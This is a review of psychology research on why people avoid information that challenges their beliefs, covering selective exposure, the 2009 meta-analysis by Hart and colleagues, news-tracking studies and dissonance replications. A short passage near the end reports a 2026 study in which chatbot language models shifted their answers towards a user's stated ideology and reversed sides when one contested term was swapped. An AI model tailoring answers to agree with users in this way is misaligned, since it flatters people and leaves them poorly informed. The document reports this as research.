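# Motivated avoidance of unwelcome information: why people block challenges to their beliefs, and what reduces it

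## What it means to avoid unwelcome information

Information avoidance is the choice to forgo or put off getting available information that could be useful. Suppose a woman who supports rent control sees a headline about a study in which rent control reduced the number of flats to let. The article is free and bears on how she will vote, but she scrolls past it. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in *Information Avoidance*, review studies of similar behaviour outside politics, including investors who stop looking at their portfolios when the market is down, patients who turn down free medical tests, and managers who would rather not hear arguments against a decision they have provisionally made. Psychologists study the feelings and motives behind this behaviour. It puzzled economists because, on the standard account of rational choice, nobody has a reason to refuse free information that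 could improve a decision.

An observer cannot tell from the scrolling alone whether the woman avoided anything, since she may have been late for a train or have read the study the week before. Golman and colleagues therefore set two conditions for active avoidance. The person must know that the information exists, and she must either have free access to it or be someone who would decline it even if access were free. The second condition is hard to check. A man who skips an expensive medical test may be saving money, dreading the result, or both, and he may use the price as an excuse to himself. The clear cases are those in which the information is free or the person gives something up to avoid it. People can also avoid information they already know, as when someone who knows that his account is empty refuses to open the bank's website.

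Health researchers define avoidance similarly. *Healthcare Information Avoidance in the Context of Caring for a Child* describes it as a decision to prevent or delay getting information that may be unwelcome. Avoidance can be active, as when someone refuses an appointment at which a doctor is likely to discuss a diagnosis, or passive, as when someone attends but does not ask about the diagnosis. "Active" here describes outward behaviour, whereas Golman and colleagues use it to describe the wish not to know. They would therefore count a patient who keeps silent for fear of the answer as an active avoider.

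### Selective exposure, motivated reasoning and confirmation bias

Selective exposure is choosing which information to look at based on whether it fits one's existing views. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) describes the usual experiment. Participants state an attitude, make a decision or report something they have done, such as smoking, and then choose what to read from a list of titles or summaries. Typically half of the items support the participant's position (congenial) and half challenge it (uncongenial). A participant who picks more congenial than uncongenial items shows a congeniality bias, which Hart and colleagues put at d = 0.36 across field and laboratory studies. The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores; researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

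Selective exposure and information avoidance overlap but are not the same. A patient who refuses to collect a test result is avoiding information, though she may have no settled view for it to contradict. A reader who chooses three articles that support her view over three that oppose it shows selective exposure, but she may not be avoiding the other three. Researchers who record only her choice cannot tell whether she was drawn to the articles she picked or averse to the ones she left.

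Motivated reasoning means evaluating evidence in a way that serves a conclusion one wants to reach. It begins once someone looks at the evidence, for example by opening an article she had wanted to avoid. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that wanting a certain conclusion affects which memories and rules of inference people use. Someone who wants to believe that she will do well at university may recall more of her past successes than her failures. But people cannot believe whatever they want. They need a justification that they think would persuade a neutral observer, and if they cannot build one, they have to accept the unwelcome conclusion. Kunda mostly did not address how people choose what to look at. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, use the term more broadly, to include selective exposure and selective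 memory as well as biased evaluation. The narrower meaning is more useful here because declining to look at evidence and judging it unfairly are different acts.

Confirmation bias covers seeking, interpreting and remembering evidence in ways that favour a belief already held, with or without a motive. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, applies the term mainly to one-sidedness that people are unaware of. A juror who settles on a verdict early and then notices only what fits it shows the bias, whereas a barrister who gathers only the evidence for her client is knowingly doing her job. Nickerson also finds the bias in people with nothing at stake, who test a guess about an arbitrary rule by trying only cases that fit the guess. This habit, called the positive test strategy, can leave a false belief in place even when nobody is trying to protect it.

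Wilful ignorance means avoiding knowledge of how one's choices affect other people, which leaves an excuse for acting selfishly. Golman and colleagues give the example of prosperous people who stay out of poor neighbourhoods, where seeing how others live might make them feel obliged to give.

### The wish to keep a view and the wish to be right

Hart and colleagues explain what people choose to read by two motives, the wish to keep an existing view (the defence motive) and the wish to hold a correct one (the accuracy motive). They start from the theory that the defence motive arises from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding thoughts that conflict with one another or with one's actions. Someone who supports rent control, for example, can avoid this discomfort by not reading the news that it has taken flats off the market. The accuracy motive should be stronger when a mistake has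 consequences for the person. A councillor who will lose her seat if the policy fails has more reason than a casual supporter to find out what it does.

Hutmacher and colleagues treat the two motives as separate, so one person can have both strongly, or neither. This makes it hard to interpret people's choices about what to read. A reader may open an article she disagrees with to find out whether she is wrong or to prepare a rebuttal, and her clicks look the same either way. Judgements are also hard to interpret. A supporter of rent control who finds the study weak may want it to be weak, but she may also have earlier evidence that makes its result improbable. People very often already believe what they want to be true, so separating the effects of desire and belief takes a specially designed study.

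### Ways of keeping a challenge out

Golman and colleagues count any behaviour or mental process as avoidance if it lets a person escape the conclusions that an unbiased look at the information would lead to. By this broad definition, the woman can avoid the study at several points, and scrolling past it is only the first.

People can avoid unwelcome information by skipping an article, changing the channel or staying away from someone likely to raise the subject. The avoidance can be temporary. In three studies, Shani, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2012, *Delaying information search*) found that people sometimes deliberately postpone getting valuable information when they fear it will spoil something they are looking forward to.

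People can avoid information even when it is already in front of them. Timothy Brock and Joe Balloun (1967) played participants speeches partly masked by noise and let them press a button to clear it. In four experiments, smokers worked harder to clear a speech denying that smoking causes cancer than one asserting it, and non-smokers did the reverse. The button is a good measure because everyone was in the room with the recording playing, and they differed only in how hard they tried to hear it.

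People can also read a challenge to their beliefs and then dismiss it. The woman may read the whole article and conclude that the cities in the study are nothing like hers. Because such an objection can be fair, this kind of avoidance is harder to identify than a refusal to look.

People can also avoid unwelcome information later, by forgetting it. Lisa Shu and Francesca Gino (2012) gave participants an opportunity to overstate their score on a paid task. Participants who cheated then recalled fewer items of a moral code they had seen earlier, even when they were paid for accurate recall. In general, though, forgetting seems to protect beliefs only weakly. Hutmacher and colleagues report that the pooled memory advantage for agreeable over disagreeable information is small and varies a good deal between studies. Remembering an opponent's argument is also useful, since people can't answer an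 argument they have forgotten.

People can also prevent unwelcome evidence from being produced. Steven Berglas and Edward Jones (1978) gave some participants insoluble questions and then told them they had done well, which gave them reason to think their success was a fluke. Before a second test, the experimenters offered a choice between a drug said to improve performance and one said to impair it. Participants who had faced insoluble questions chose the impairing drug more often than those who had faced soluble ones. A bad score after taking it would be weak evidence about their ability. Psychologists call this self-handicapping, and it mainly protects beliefs about oneself.

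Finally, people can block the person who challenges their beliefs. In *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2024) created accounts that looked like those of ordinary Democrats and Republicans, and had them follow about 2,000 politically active users at random. Users were roughly 12 times as likely to block an account from the opposing party as one from their own. The gap was only about six percentage points, so most people blocked neither. In a second experiment that included politically neutral accounts, users were about four times as likely to block the opposing party as a neutral account, and they blocked their own party and neutral accounts at similar rates.

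Those figures alone don't show that people wanted to escape arguments. The accounts reposted partisan news, and the Republican ones reposted lower-quality material and more toxic language, so some users may have been screening out low-quality or toxic posts. But the pattern also appeared, at a ratio of about three to one relative to a neutral account, in a survey experiment with profiles that had no posts. Martel and colleagues asked those who had blocked an account for their main reason. The most common answer, from 27%, was that they never wanted to see what the account posted; about 5% said they never wanted the account to see their own posts. Only 96 people had blocked anyone in these surveys, so the percentages are rough.

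### What free information is worth

Calling any of this odd requires a standard for what a person who cared only about deciding well would do. The usual standard comes from *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked ten years earlier why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) sets out Good's proof and traces its forerunners, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a proof by the statistician L. J. Savage.

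Suppose that a person must choose one of several acts *a*, and that the result depends on which of several hypotheses *h* is true. Let P(h) be her probability for each hypothesis and u(a, h) the value to her of act *a* if *h* is true. If she chooses now, she takes the act with the highest expected value and can expect

maxₐ Σₕ P(h) u(a, h).

Now let her make a free observation before choosing, with possible results *e*. She will take whichever act is best given the result she gets. Looking ahead, she can expect

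Σₑ maxₐ Σₕ P(h) P(e | h) u(a, h).

Good proved that the second quantity is never smaller than the first. This is because a person who chooses without the observation must pick one act for all possible results, while a person who chooses after it can pick an act for each result, including the same act every time. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare a government that must impose one tax regime on the whole United States with a government that may give each state the regime that suits it best. The second government does at least as well in every state, and so at least as well overall. The difference between the two quantities is the value of information, which is how much better a person expects her decisions to turn out with the information than without it. It is zero when the same act would be best whatever she saw.

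Suppose someone guesses which of two answers, A or B, is true. A correct guess pays 1 and a wrong one pays nothing. Before guessing, she may read an expert's report, which is right 80% of the time whichever answer is true. The table gives the probability of each combination of true answer and reported answer, for a reader who starts out 60% sure of A and for one who starts out 90% sure.

| | 60% sure of A | 90% sure of A |
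|---|---|---|
| A is true, report gives A | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| A is true, report gives B | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| B is true, report gives A | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| B is true, report gives B | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Best guess if the report gives B | B | A |
| Expected pay without the report | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Expected pay with the report | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The first reader should guess whatever the report gives. She then wins whenever the report is right, which has probability 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.80, and the report is worth 0.20 to her. For the second reader, a report giving B is a real challenge, because it lowers her probability for A from 0.90 to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. But A is still the better guess, so she guesses A either way and expects 0.90 with or without the report. A reader who is more than 80% sure before seeing a report of this quality cannot gain from it.

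So a confident person may lose nothing by skipping an article, at least for the decision at hand, and if it takes five minutes to read, she has a reason to skip it. But the theorem can't explain why someone would pay not to see the article, because it implies that free information never has negative value.

That result holds on average, but a particular report can mislead, and the first reader will follow it to the wrong answer one time in five. The proof also assumes that the person revises her beliefs by the rules of probability, that she then chooses the act with the highest expected value, and that looking does not change the facts on which her success depends. Bargaining often violates the last assumption. Golman and colleagues mention a union leader who chooses not to poll the workers on management's first offer, because his bargaining position is stronger while nobody knows how little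 they would accept.

Ahmed and Salow go further and argue that the theorem can fail for a person on her own, looking at a clock. The clock has sixty unmarked positions, and at a glance she can place the hand only to within one position on either side. If the hand is at 53, she can narrow it only to 52, 53 or 54, two of which are even. Looking therefore always makes the wrong answer to "odd or even?" seem likelier. If she were offered a 60-cent bet on either answer that paid a dollar for a win, she would decline both bets before looking, but after looking she would buy the one that is bound to lose. The example depends on the disputed idea that she cannot tell exactly what her own evidence is, and people reading a headline or a test result are seldom in that position.

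Ordinary avoidance departs from the benchmark in simpler ways. People may care about their beliefs apart from any decision. A dieter may enjoy a dessert more without knowing the calorie count, for example, and some economists model this by assigning utility to beliefs themselves. Information may also take time and attention, in which case it isn't free in Good's sense, though Golman and colleagues do not count ignoring information to save attention as active avoidance. People may also misjudge how knowing will feel. Golman and colleagues note that knowing the worst often causes less anxiety than suspecting it, so someone who puts off a test to avoid worry may worry more as a result.

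## How strongly people prefer information that agrees with them

Most research on this question has tested a prediction that Festinger (1957) made in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*. He argued that people who hold conflicting thoughts try to reduce the discomfort this causes and avoid information likely to increase it. For example, a smoker who has heard that smoking is harmful would eagerly read criticisms of the research and avoid articles that praised it. Festinger expected the avoidance to be stronger when the conflicting thoughts are important and make up a large share of what the person thinks on the subject. Soley (1981), in *A Set Theory Investigation of the Selective Exposure Hypothesis*, explains that Festinger expected people whose discomfort has reached its maximum to start looking for opposing information instead.

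### Early experiments and their critics

To test the prediction, psychologists asked participants to state a view or make a choice, then offered them material on both sides. In a 1961 experiment by Adams, mothers said whether heredity or environment mattered more in a child's development, then chose which side to hear a speech for. They overwhelmingly chose the speech that agreed with them.

Other results were less clear. Mills, Aronson and Robinson (1959) let students choose between an essay exam and an objective one, then had them rank six articles by interest. When the titles were favourable, students preferred articles about the exam they had picked, but when the titles were critical, they were equally interested in articles about either exam.

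Jonathan Freedman and David Sears reviewed this work in 1965 and concluded that the laboratory evidence did not support Festinger. Three of the 14 laboratory studies they examined found a preference for supportive information. The other 11 found no preference, found a preference for opposing information or had unclear results.

Field studies showed that people mostly encountered views like their own, but Freedman and Sears pointed out that this could happen without anybody choosing it. A farmer in a Republican county hears Republican arguments from his neighbours and reads them in the local paper, regardless of what he would pick from a balanced list. They called this "de facto" selectivity, and suggested that race, education and religion could account for the field findings.

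Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues found that during the 1940 American election campaign, Republicans read mainly pro-Republican material, while Democrats read both sides equally. But the Republican Party had spent more than twice as much as the Democrats, so voters had access to more Republican material. After allowing for this, Sears and Freedman concluded that Democrats had been more selective.

Soley found that their reviews, which appeared between 1965 and 1971, covered 20 studies and left out 16 others from the same period. He also noted that experimenters had assumed a decision would produce dissonance but had never shown that their participants felt any. A defender of the theory could therefore always explain a failed experiment by saying that no dissonance had arisen.

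Many of the experiments also could not distinguish avoiding one side from liking the other. Rhine made this point in 1967 about a study in which people ranked articles by interest. Smokers gave an article called "Smoking Does Not Lead to Lung Cancer" an average rank of 3.44, and non-smokers gave it 8.72. The difference could mean that smokers wanted the reassurance or that non-smokers avoided an article they thought was wrong.

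Soley suspected that people often choose what they recognise and overlook the rest. He measured how familiar people were with various political figures and how similar they felt to them, then two weeks later left each person in a room with books attributed to those figures. His measures explained over half of the variation in whether people picked a book by a familiar figure, but predicted poorly whether they picked one by a figure like themselves. Outside the laboratory, people tend to know their own side's writers best, so a preference for the familiar would look much like a preference for agreement.

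### The average preference and what changes it

Hart and colleagues' 2009 analysis brought together 67 reports with 300 separate groups of participants, just under 8,000 people in all. Their average of d = 0.36 is easier to picture as a choice between two articles, one on each side. To turn choices into effect sizes, Hart and colleagues divided the natural logarithm of the odds by 1.81. Running the conversion backwards gives

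odds = e^(1.81 × 0.36) ≈ 1.92.

Someone with no preference would pick the article that agrees with them half the time. At odds of 1.92 to 1, people pick it about 66% of the time and the opposing article about 34%. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, told the Illinois News Bureau that people's willingness to seek out the other side close to one time in three was good news.

The strength of the preference varied widely around the average. If the 300 groups had differed only by chance, the statistic Hart and colleagues used to measure the spread would have been near 299, but it was 1,355. They therefore looked for conditions that made the preference stronger or weaker. The table gives the main ones, and its last column converts each effect size into a choice between two articles, as above.

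| Condition | Groups | d | Share picking the agreeing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue tied to lasting values | 120 | 0.51 | 72% |
| Issue not tied to lasting values | 180 | 0.24 | 61% |
| Closed-minded participants | 6 | 0.69 | 78% |
| Open-minded participants | 6 | 0.11 | 55% |
| Low confidence in one's view | 40 | 0.45 | 69% |
| High confidence in one's view | 36 | 0.23 | 60% |
| View just challenged | 24 | 0.27 | 62% |
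| View just supported | 19 | 0.16 | 57% |
| View neither challenged nor supported | 257 | 0.38 | 67% |
| Agreeing material from experts | 173 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Agreeing material from novices or peers | 23 | 0.00 | 50% |
| Agreeing material more useful | 17 | 0.54 | 73% |
| Both sides equally useful | 272 | 0.38 | 67% |
| Opposing material more useful | 11 | −0.39 | 33% |

Most of these results fit a defence motive. People were more one-sided about abortion or raising children than about choosing a gift or hiring a manager. They were also more one-sided when they had committed to a view, for instance by defending it to an audience or putting a lot of effort into it. Studies that compared levels of commitment directly found a preference of 0.43 when commitment was high and 0.15 when it was low. The difference between closed-minded and open-minded people is large, but it comes from only six groups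 of each.

Confident participants were more even-handed, which may seem surprising because a confident person has the least to gain from reading the other side. Hart and colleagues' explanation is that people who doubt they could answer a challenge have more reason to avoid it. But their measure of confidence was broad and included people who said they were sure, people who had been told by an experimenter that they judged such matters well, people in a good mood and people who were rarely anxious.

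Two other results fit the defence motive less well. Festinger's theory implies that people whose views have just been challenged should be especially keen on reassurance, but they were no more one-sided than people whose views had been neither challenged nor supported. The theory also doesn't clearly explain why the preference vanishes when the material comes from a novice, such as a schoolboy. Hart and colleagues argue that weak opposing arguments aren't threatening and weak supporting ones aren't much comfort. But in nearly all the studies both sides' material was of about the same quality (the correlation was 0.96), so we can't tell from the analysis which of the two mattered. A wish for good information could also explain the result, since it would give people little reason to favour a novice's articles just because they agreed with them.

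The reversal in the last row came from experiments that gave people a use for the other side's arguments. In one of them, Canon (1964) had participants answer questions on four case studies and told some that they would have to defend their last answer in a debate. Those who expected a debate and felt confident preferred to read material against their answer. Hart and colleagues count usefulness as a sign of the accuracy motive, which is generous, because a debater who studies her opponent's case may only want to win. Their other sign was whether a mistake would affect the participant personally, as when women choosing between two men from photographs believed that they would really go on the date. Having a personal stake did not weaken the preference for agreeable information. In one version of the analysis it was associated with a stronger preference, but the difference disappeared once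 Hart and colleagues took account of how closely the issue touched people's values.

The conditions linked to the defence motive together explained 13% of the variation between groups, and those linked to the accuracy motive explained another 7%, leaving about four-fifths unexplained. Some of the unexplained variation must be chance, since the groups averaged about 27 people. To check whether their results came from comparing very different studies, Hart and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the studies that themselves varied a given condition, and found broadly the same pattern.

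People may also search more fairly while they are still making up their minds. In three studies reported in *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, people who already leaned towards one option did not favour it when choosing what to read before the decision. Most said they were aiming for a balance of positive and negative information. But their ratings of the information they found favoured the option they preferred, both before and after they chose.

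### How far the average can be trusted

The median study behind the figure of 0.36 dates from 1981, before news websites and smartphones existed. University students made up 84% of the groups and high school pupils another 12%. The 13 groups that included other people showed a stronger preference (d = 0.66), so results from students may understate the preference among adults in general, but 13 groups are too few to settle it. Most participants also had few articles to choose from, typically two on each side.

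Averages of published studies can be too high if researchers fail to publish weak results. Hart and colleagues checked for this with a funnel plot, a graph of each group's result against its size. Results vary more among small groups than among large ones, so the points should form a funnel around the average. If small studies with weak results are missing, one side of the funnel looks empty. Hart and colleagues saw no such gap, and a second graph, which compared the results with a normal distribution, also looked sound. Both checks rely on visual judgment, so they could miss a modest bias.

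There is one hint that any publication bias could have made the preference look weaker than it is. Seven groups from dissertations and theses averaged d = 1.00, compared with 0.35 for journal articles. Hart and colleagues suggest that after the dispute over Festinger's prediction, journal editors may have been willing to publish results that went against it. But eight groups from other unpublished work averaged only 0.28, and both unpublished averages come from too few groups to be reliable.

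### Giving up money to avoid the other side

In most of these experiments, picking the agreeing article cost nothing. Frimer, Skitka and Motyl (2017) attached a small cost to it in *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure*. In September 2015 they asked 202 American adults whether same-sex marriage should be legal nationwide. By default, participants would read eight statements against their own position, answer a question about each, and enter a draw for $10. They could switch to eight statements supporting their position, but the draw would then be for $7.

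Overall, 63% of people switched, including 64% of those who supported same-sex marriage and 61% of those who opposed it. When Frimer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 245 new participants, 62% switched, and the two sides again did so at about the same rate. People with more extreme political views were no more likely to switch than moderates.

The result is easy to overstate. Participants gave up a chance at an extra $3, and the instructions did not state the odds. If there was one winner among the 202 people, the larger prize was worth about a cent and a half more to each of them. Frimer and colleagues also note that they did not offer a neutral option, such as statements on a subject about which participants had no opinion. Without one, nobody can tell how many people gave up the money to avoid the other side, how many did so to read their own, and how many picked the option that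 named their position without thinking about the money. A majority passed up the larger prize, but the experiment does not show how much they would have paid.

In four further studies, Frimer and colleagues asked people how interested they were in hearing from those who shared their views and those who did not. The questions covered past and future elections in the United States and Canada, and issues such as abortion, gun control and marijuana. Liberals and conservatives both preferred to hear from people who agreed with them. They expected that listening to opponents would be frustrating and might damage the relationship, which the next section discusses. They also knew less about the other side than about their own, so they were not avoiding arguments they already knew. Across all the studies, with 2,417 participants, the preference was d = 0.63 for liberals and 0.58 for conservatives,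 a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Earlier findings differed on whether liberals or conservatives are more selective. Iyengar and colleagues found in 2008 that Republicans were more selective than Democrats during the 2000 presidential campaign, while Bakshy and colleagues found in 2015 that conservatives on Facebook were more likely than liberals to click on posts from the other side. Frimer and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the settings, where the two sides may have had different options. They argue that liberals and conservatives appear similarly selective when researchers give them the same choice.

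### What people read on the web

Since the 2010s, researchers have been able to record which news sites people visit, with their permission. *(Almost) Everything in Moderation* (2021) finds that the news diets of Democrats and Republicans overlapped by nearly 65% in 2015 and roughly 50% in 2016, more than they would if the laboratory preference carried over fully. A small group of partisans accounted for a disproportionate amount of the traffic to slanted sites. According to *Political Polarization in Online News Consumption* (2021), Flaxman, Goel and Rao similarly found, in the browsing histories of 50,000 American users in 2016, that most people concentrated their visits on a few mainstream outlets.

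These findings conflict with the laboratory results less than they seem to. Participants in an experiment must choose among articles on one disputed subject, whereas people at home can read something else, such as the football results. Records of visits usually show which outlet a person read but not which articles, so they can miss readers of a neutral newspaper who skip the articles they would dislike. Overlap between two groups is also a poor measure of how one-sided any one person's reading is on the few issues they care about most.

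Studies of web browsing also leave out television, which has a larger news audience, as Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences*. *Partisan Enclaves and Information Bazaars* questions the web results themselves, noting that it would be remarkable if, as earlier studies implied, most Republicans preferred neutral sources to online news in the style of Fox News.

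Tracking can also help separate what people choose from what they are shown. On a search engine, researchers can record both the results on the page and the ones people click. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022) reports that people engaged with more partisan news than Google had shown them, so the search results alone do not explain the slant of what they read. Some of the difference may come from habit, as when someone goes straight to a favourite site every morning.

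In a more recent study, Michael Heseltine, Hennes Barnehl and Magdalena Wojcieszak examined how people's reading changes when the news is bad for their own party (described in Petrova, 2026, *Democrats and Republicans show different reactions to unfavorable news*). They analysed more than 27 million web visits by 2,462 American adults over nine months of 2019. They trained software to recognise headlines that were negative about either party, then compared people's reading with the tone of the news over the preceding few days.

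When the news was bad for Democrats, Democrats read as much as usual but turned from politics and economics to subjects such as sport, crime and entertainment. When it was bad for Republicans, Republicans read slightly more news, mainly from conservative outlets. The researchers also found that members of both parties tended to stop reading the news sooner after a story that put their own party in a bad light. After one that put the other party in a bad light, they went on to read more political news and more negative stories.

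These patterns are hard to attribute to de facto selectivity, since a person's education and neighbourhood do not change between one article and the next. They also suggest that people avoid unwelcome news partly by leaving, which an experiment that offers a choice between two articles cannot measure. But the differences between the parties may be specific to 2019, when the first impeachment proceedings against Donald Trump made the news worse for Republicans than for Democrats most of the time. The data also cover only desktop and laptop computers.

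### Looking for opponents to answer

In *Online Interaction Turns the Congeniality Bias Into an Uncongeniality Bias*, Buder, Zimmermann and Buttliere (2023) proposed that people prefer to read comments they agree with but prefer to reply to comments they disagree with. They tested this in three experiments with a total of 320 German students, using invented forum comments for and against alternative medicine.

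In the first experiment, 96 students read 24 comments each and could reply to any of them. They wrote 553 replies, answering about a quarter of the comments they read. The further a comment was from a student's own view, the more likely the student was to answer it. Buder and colleagues had the replies rated for their position, which confirmed that when students answered opposing comments, they mostly did so to disagree. Emotional language in a comment made no clear difference.

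In the second experiment, Buder and colleagues asked 58 students how much they wanted to read more about each of 16 comments, and asked 60 others how much they wanted to reply to each of the same comments. Students asked about reading favoured comments close to their own views, while those asked about replying favoured comments far from them.

The students' choices also depended on how good they thought a comment was. Students choosing what to read favoured comments they agreed with, but only among those they considered good. Students choosing what to answer were most drawn to opposing comments they considered poor. This suggests that many were looking for an easy target, though they may also have thought a comment poor because they disagreed with it.

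In the third experiment, students were keener to answer opponents when most comments agreed with the students' own view. The students' views also became slightly more extreme in that condition, but the evidence for this was weak. Buder and colleagues had planned to exclude students who misjudged the balance of the discussion, but this rule proved too strict. It left 106 of the 180 students who had finished, only 20 of them in discussions where most comments opposed their view. The results were similar when the researchers dropped the rule.

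Daniel Mochon and Janet Schwartz have described the same reversal on social media, where people can engage more with content that contradicts their ideology. They call it the confrontation effect. Like Canon's debaters, people who look for opponents to answer expose themselves to opposing views, but they may not be considering those views.

### News choices and conversations with ChatGPT

Spreen and Jost (2026), in *Attitudes or Emotions as News Compasses?*, ran a newer version of the standard experiment in Germany in June 2025. They offered 1,002 people news about migration that varied in position (for, against or balanced) and emotional tone (positive, negative or unemotional). Overall, people most often chose negative news and news opposed to migration, and least often chose positive news and news in favour of it. People of any opinion may find bad news more interesting, so these overall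 figures do not show a preference for agreement. But when Spreen and Jost took people's existing views into account, most people chose news that agreed with them. Feeling negative about migration also made people more likely to choose negative news, though their existing views predicted their choices more strongly and consistently.

Unlike someone choosing from a list of headlines, a person using an AI chatbot can ask for anything, including arguments against their own views. *In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo?* examines how people use ChatGPT on political subjects such as immigration. Its first study collected prompts from two samples of just over 500 people and found little sign that they asked for agreement and no sign that they avoided opposing views.

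The preference was clearer once ChatGPT had given an answer. In an experiment with 970 people, those whose answer went against their views found it less credible than others found balanced or agreeing answers, and they became more likely to look for information on their own side. In another, 495 people chose among previews of arguments from ChatGPT and picked more that agreed with them than did not. So people were fairly even-handed when they typed their own questions and more one-sided when they chose from a menu of positions, as in the standard experiment. People who scored high on intellectual humility, a readiness to accept that they might be wrong, were more open to information on both sides.

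*Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested whether the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT answer a political question differently depending on how a user phrases it. Replacing one contested term with its rival, while asking the same question, reversed the side the answer favoured in 16.9% of paired questions for models that anyone can download, and in 4.2% for commercial models that companies keep private. When users stated their ideology, the answers moved towards it. A user could therefore receive agreement she had not asked for, much as people with like-minded neighbours do.

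## Why a challenge is unpleasant

The supporter of rent control who scrolls past the article could read it, decide it is wrong and forget it, so she presumably avoids it because she expects reading it to feel bad. Minson and Dorison (2022), in *Why is exposure to opposing views aversive?*, point out that researchers have long assumed that opposing views cause negative feelings without settling why merely seeing one should. They compare three explanations. An opposing view may threaten a person's opinion of herself, it may seem so plainly wrong that hearing it is annoying, or it may take effort to think about. Other explanations involve her friends and allies, who may think less of her for reading opposing views.

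All of these explanations predict that the woman will scroll past, so we can't tell them apart from that behaviour alone. They differ on what she feels as she scrolls and what would make her willing to stop and read.

### Conflict with one's own beliefs and actions

In Festinger's theory, the study would make the woman uncomfortable because it conflicts with her belief that rent control helps tenants and with what she has told her friends. If she reads it anyway, she can relieve the discomfort by changing her mind, finding fault with the study or deciding that the issue matters less than she had thought. In some later versions of the theory, the conflict hurts mainly because she thinks of herself as sensible and honest, and the study suggests that she was gullible and misled her friends.

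If the theory is right, people should most dislike challenges to views they have acted on or defended in public. They should feel more uneasy about themselves than annoyed with the other side, and they should mind a challenge less once something else has relieved the unease. In the 2009 analysis by Hart and colleagues, committed participants were more one-sided in choosing information, which fits the first prediction. But people may also commit themselves to the views they are surest of, so certainty could explain the result.

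In some experiments, psychologists have people reflect on something they value about themselves before they meet a challenge, so that being wrong on one issue threatens their self-worth less. Several early experiments found that this reduced signs of motivated reasoning, but when Lyons and colleagues analysed larger and more recent studies in 2021, they found no consistent effect.

### Writing an essay against one's own view

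Much of the evidence for dissonance comes from experiments in which people act against an attitude and researchers then check whether the attitude has changed. In the most common version, called induced compliance, students write an essay in favour of a policy they dislike. The experimenter tells some students to write it and reminds others that they may refuse. Students who had no choice can blame the experimenter, but those who agreed freely can't, so they should feel more dissonance. They can end it by deciding that the policy is not so bad. Croyle and Cooper reported this result in 1983, using a proposed ban on alcohol on campus. Their study had only 30 students, and its effect of d = 2.40 was several times the usual size in social psychology.

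Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran a modified version with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. In nearly all the laboratories, the unpopular policy was a rise in tuition fees. One group agreed to write arguments for the rise after hearing that the choice was theirs, and a second was instructed to write the same arguments. A third group freely agreed to write about other matters that the university should look into, so they had not contradicted themselves. The students had five minutes and were told that a university committee would read what they wrote.

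The table gives the average answers after Vaidis and colleagues removed students who guessed the purpose of the study or did not meet other conditions. The figures for support before the essay come only from students who had answered a survey at least a week earlier.

| | Free to refuse, wrote for the policy | Told to write for the policy | Free to refuse, wrote on other matters |
|---|---|---|---|
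| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy before (1 to 9) | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Support for the policy after (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel freer but had no detectable effect on their attitudes (d = −0.03, against 0.81 in an earlier pooled estimate for experiments of this kind). Students who wrote in favour of the fee rise ended up less hostile to it than students who wrote about something else (d = 0.26), whether or not they had a choice. The results did not differ reliably between laboratories, and did not change when Vaidis and colleagues left out students who had ignored the instructions.

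The effect that remained could still be dissonance, because Festinger's original theory was about inconsistency and later researchers made free choice essential. But someone who spends five minutes thinking of reasons for a fee rise may also talk herself into it without any discomfort. Students who argued against their own view did report more discomfort and conflict than the others, as the theory predicts, but these feelings did not explain the change in attitude. Among students who were free to refuse, those who felt worse ended up less favourable to the policy. When Vaidis and colleagues controlled for discomfort, the gap in support between the students who were free to refuse and those who wrote on other matters grew from 0.46 to 0.51 points. When they controlled for feelings of conflict, it grew to 0.63. If discomfort had changed students' minds, the gap should have shrunk. However,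 the students rated their feelings after giving their attitudes, so some may already have felt relieved.

Critics replied that the students without a choice had rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they may also have felt some dissonance, which would explain why the two groups had similar results. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answered that researchers had counted nine earlier studies as support for the theory even though ratings in the same condition were higher still. They also listed about a hundred earlier experiments of this type. Most had fewer than 25 people per condition, and none was preregistered. Sleegers and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the theory, since they tested only one of the methods for studying it. But they warn that it allows so many ways of relieving dissonance that a defender can explain away almost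 any failure. Soley had made a similar complaint about the early work on selective exposure.

The replication is only indirect evidence about avoidance, because nobody in it chose what to read. The students also argued for something they opposed, whereas reading an opposing article involves no such inconsistency. The result weakens a finding that many psychologists took as strong evidence that dissonance changes minds, and leaves open whether people avoid articles to escape dissonance. The students who felt worst also changed their opinions least, as one would expect if people protect a view because having it challenged hurts. But strong opinions could produce both the discomfort and the resistance.

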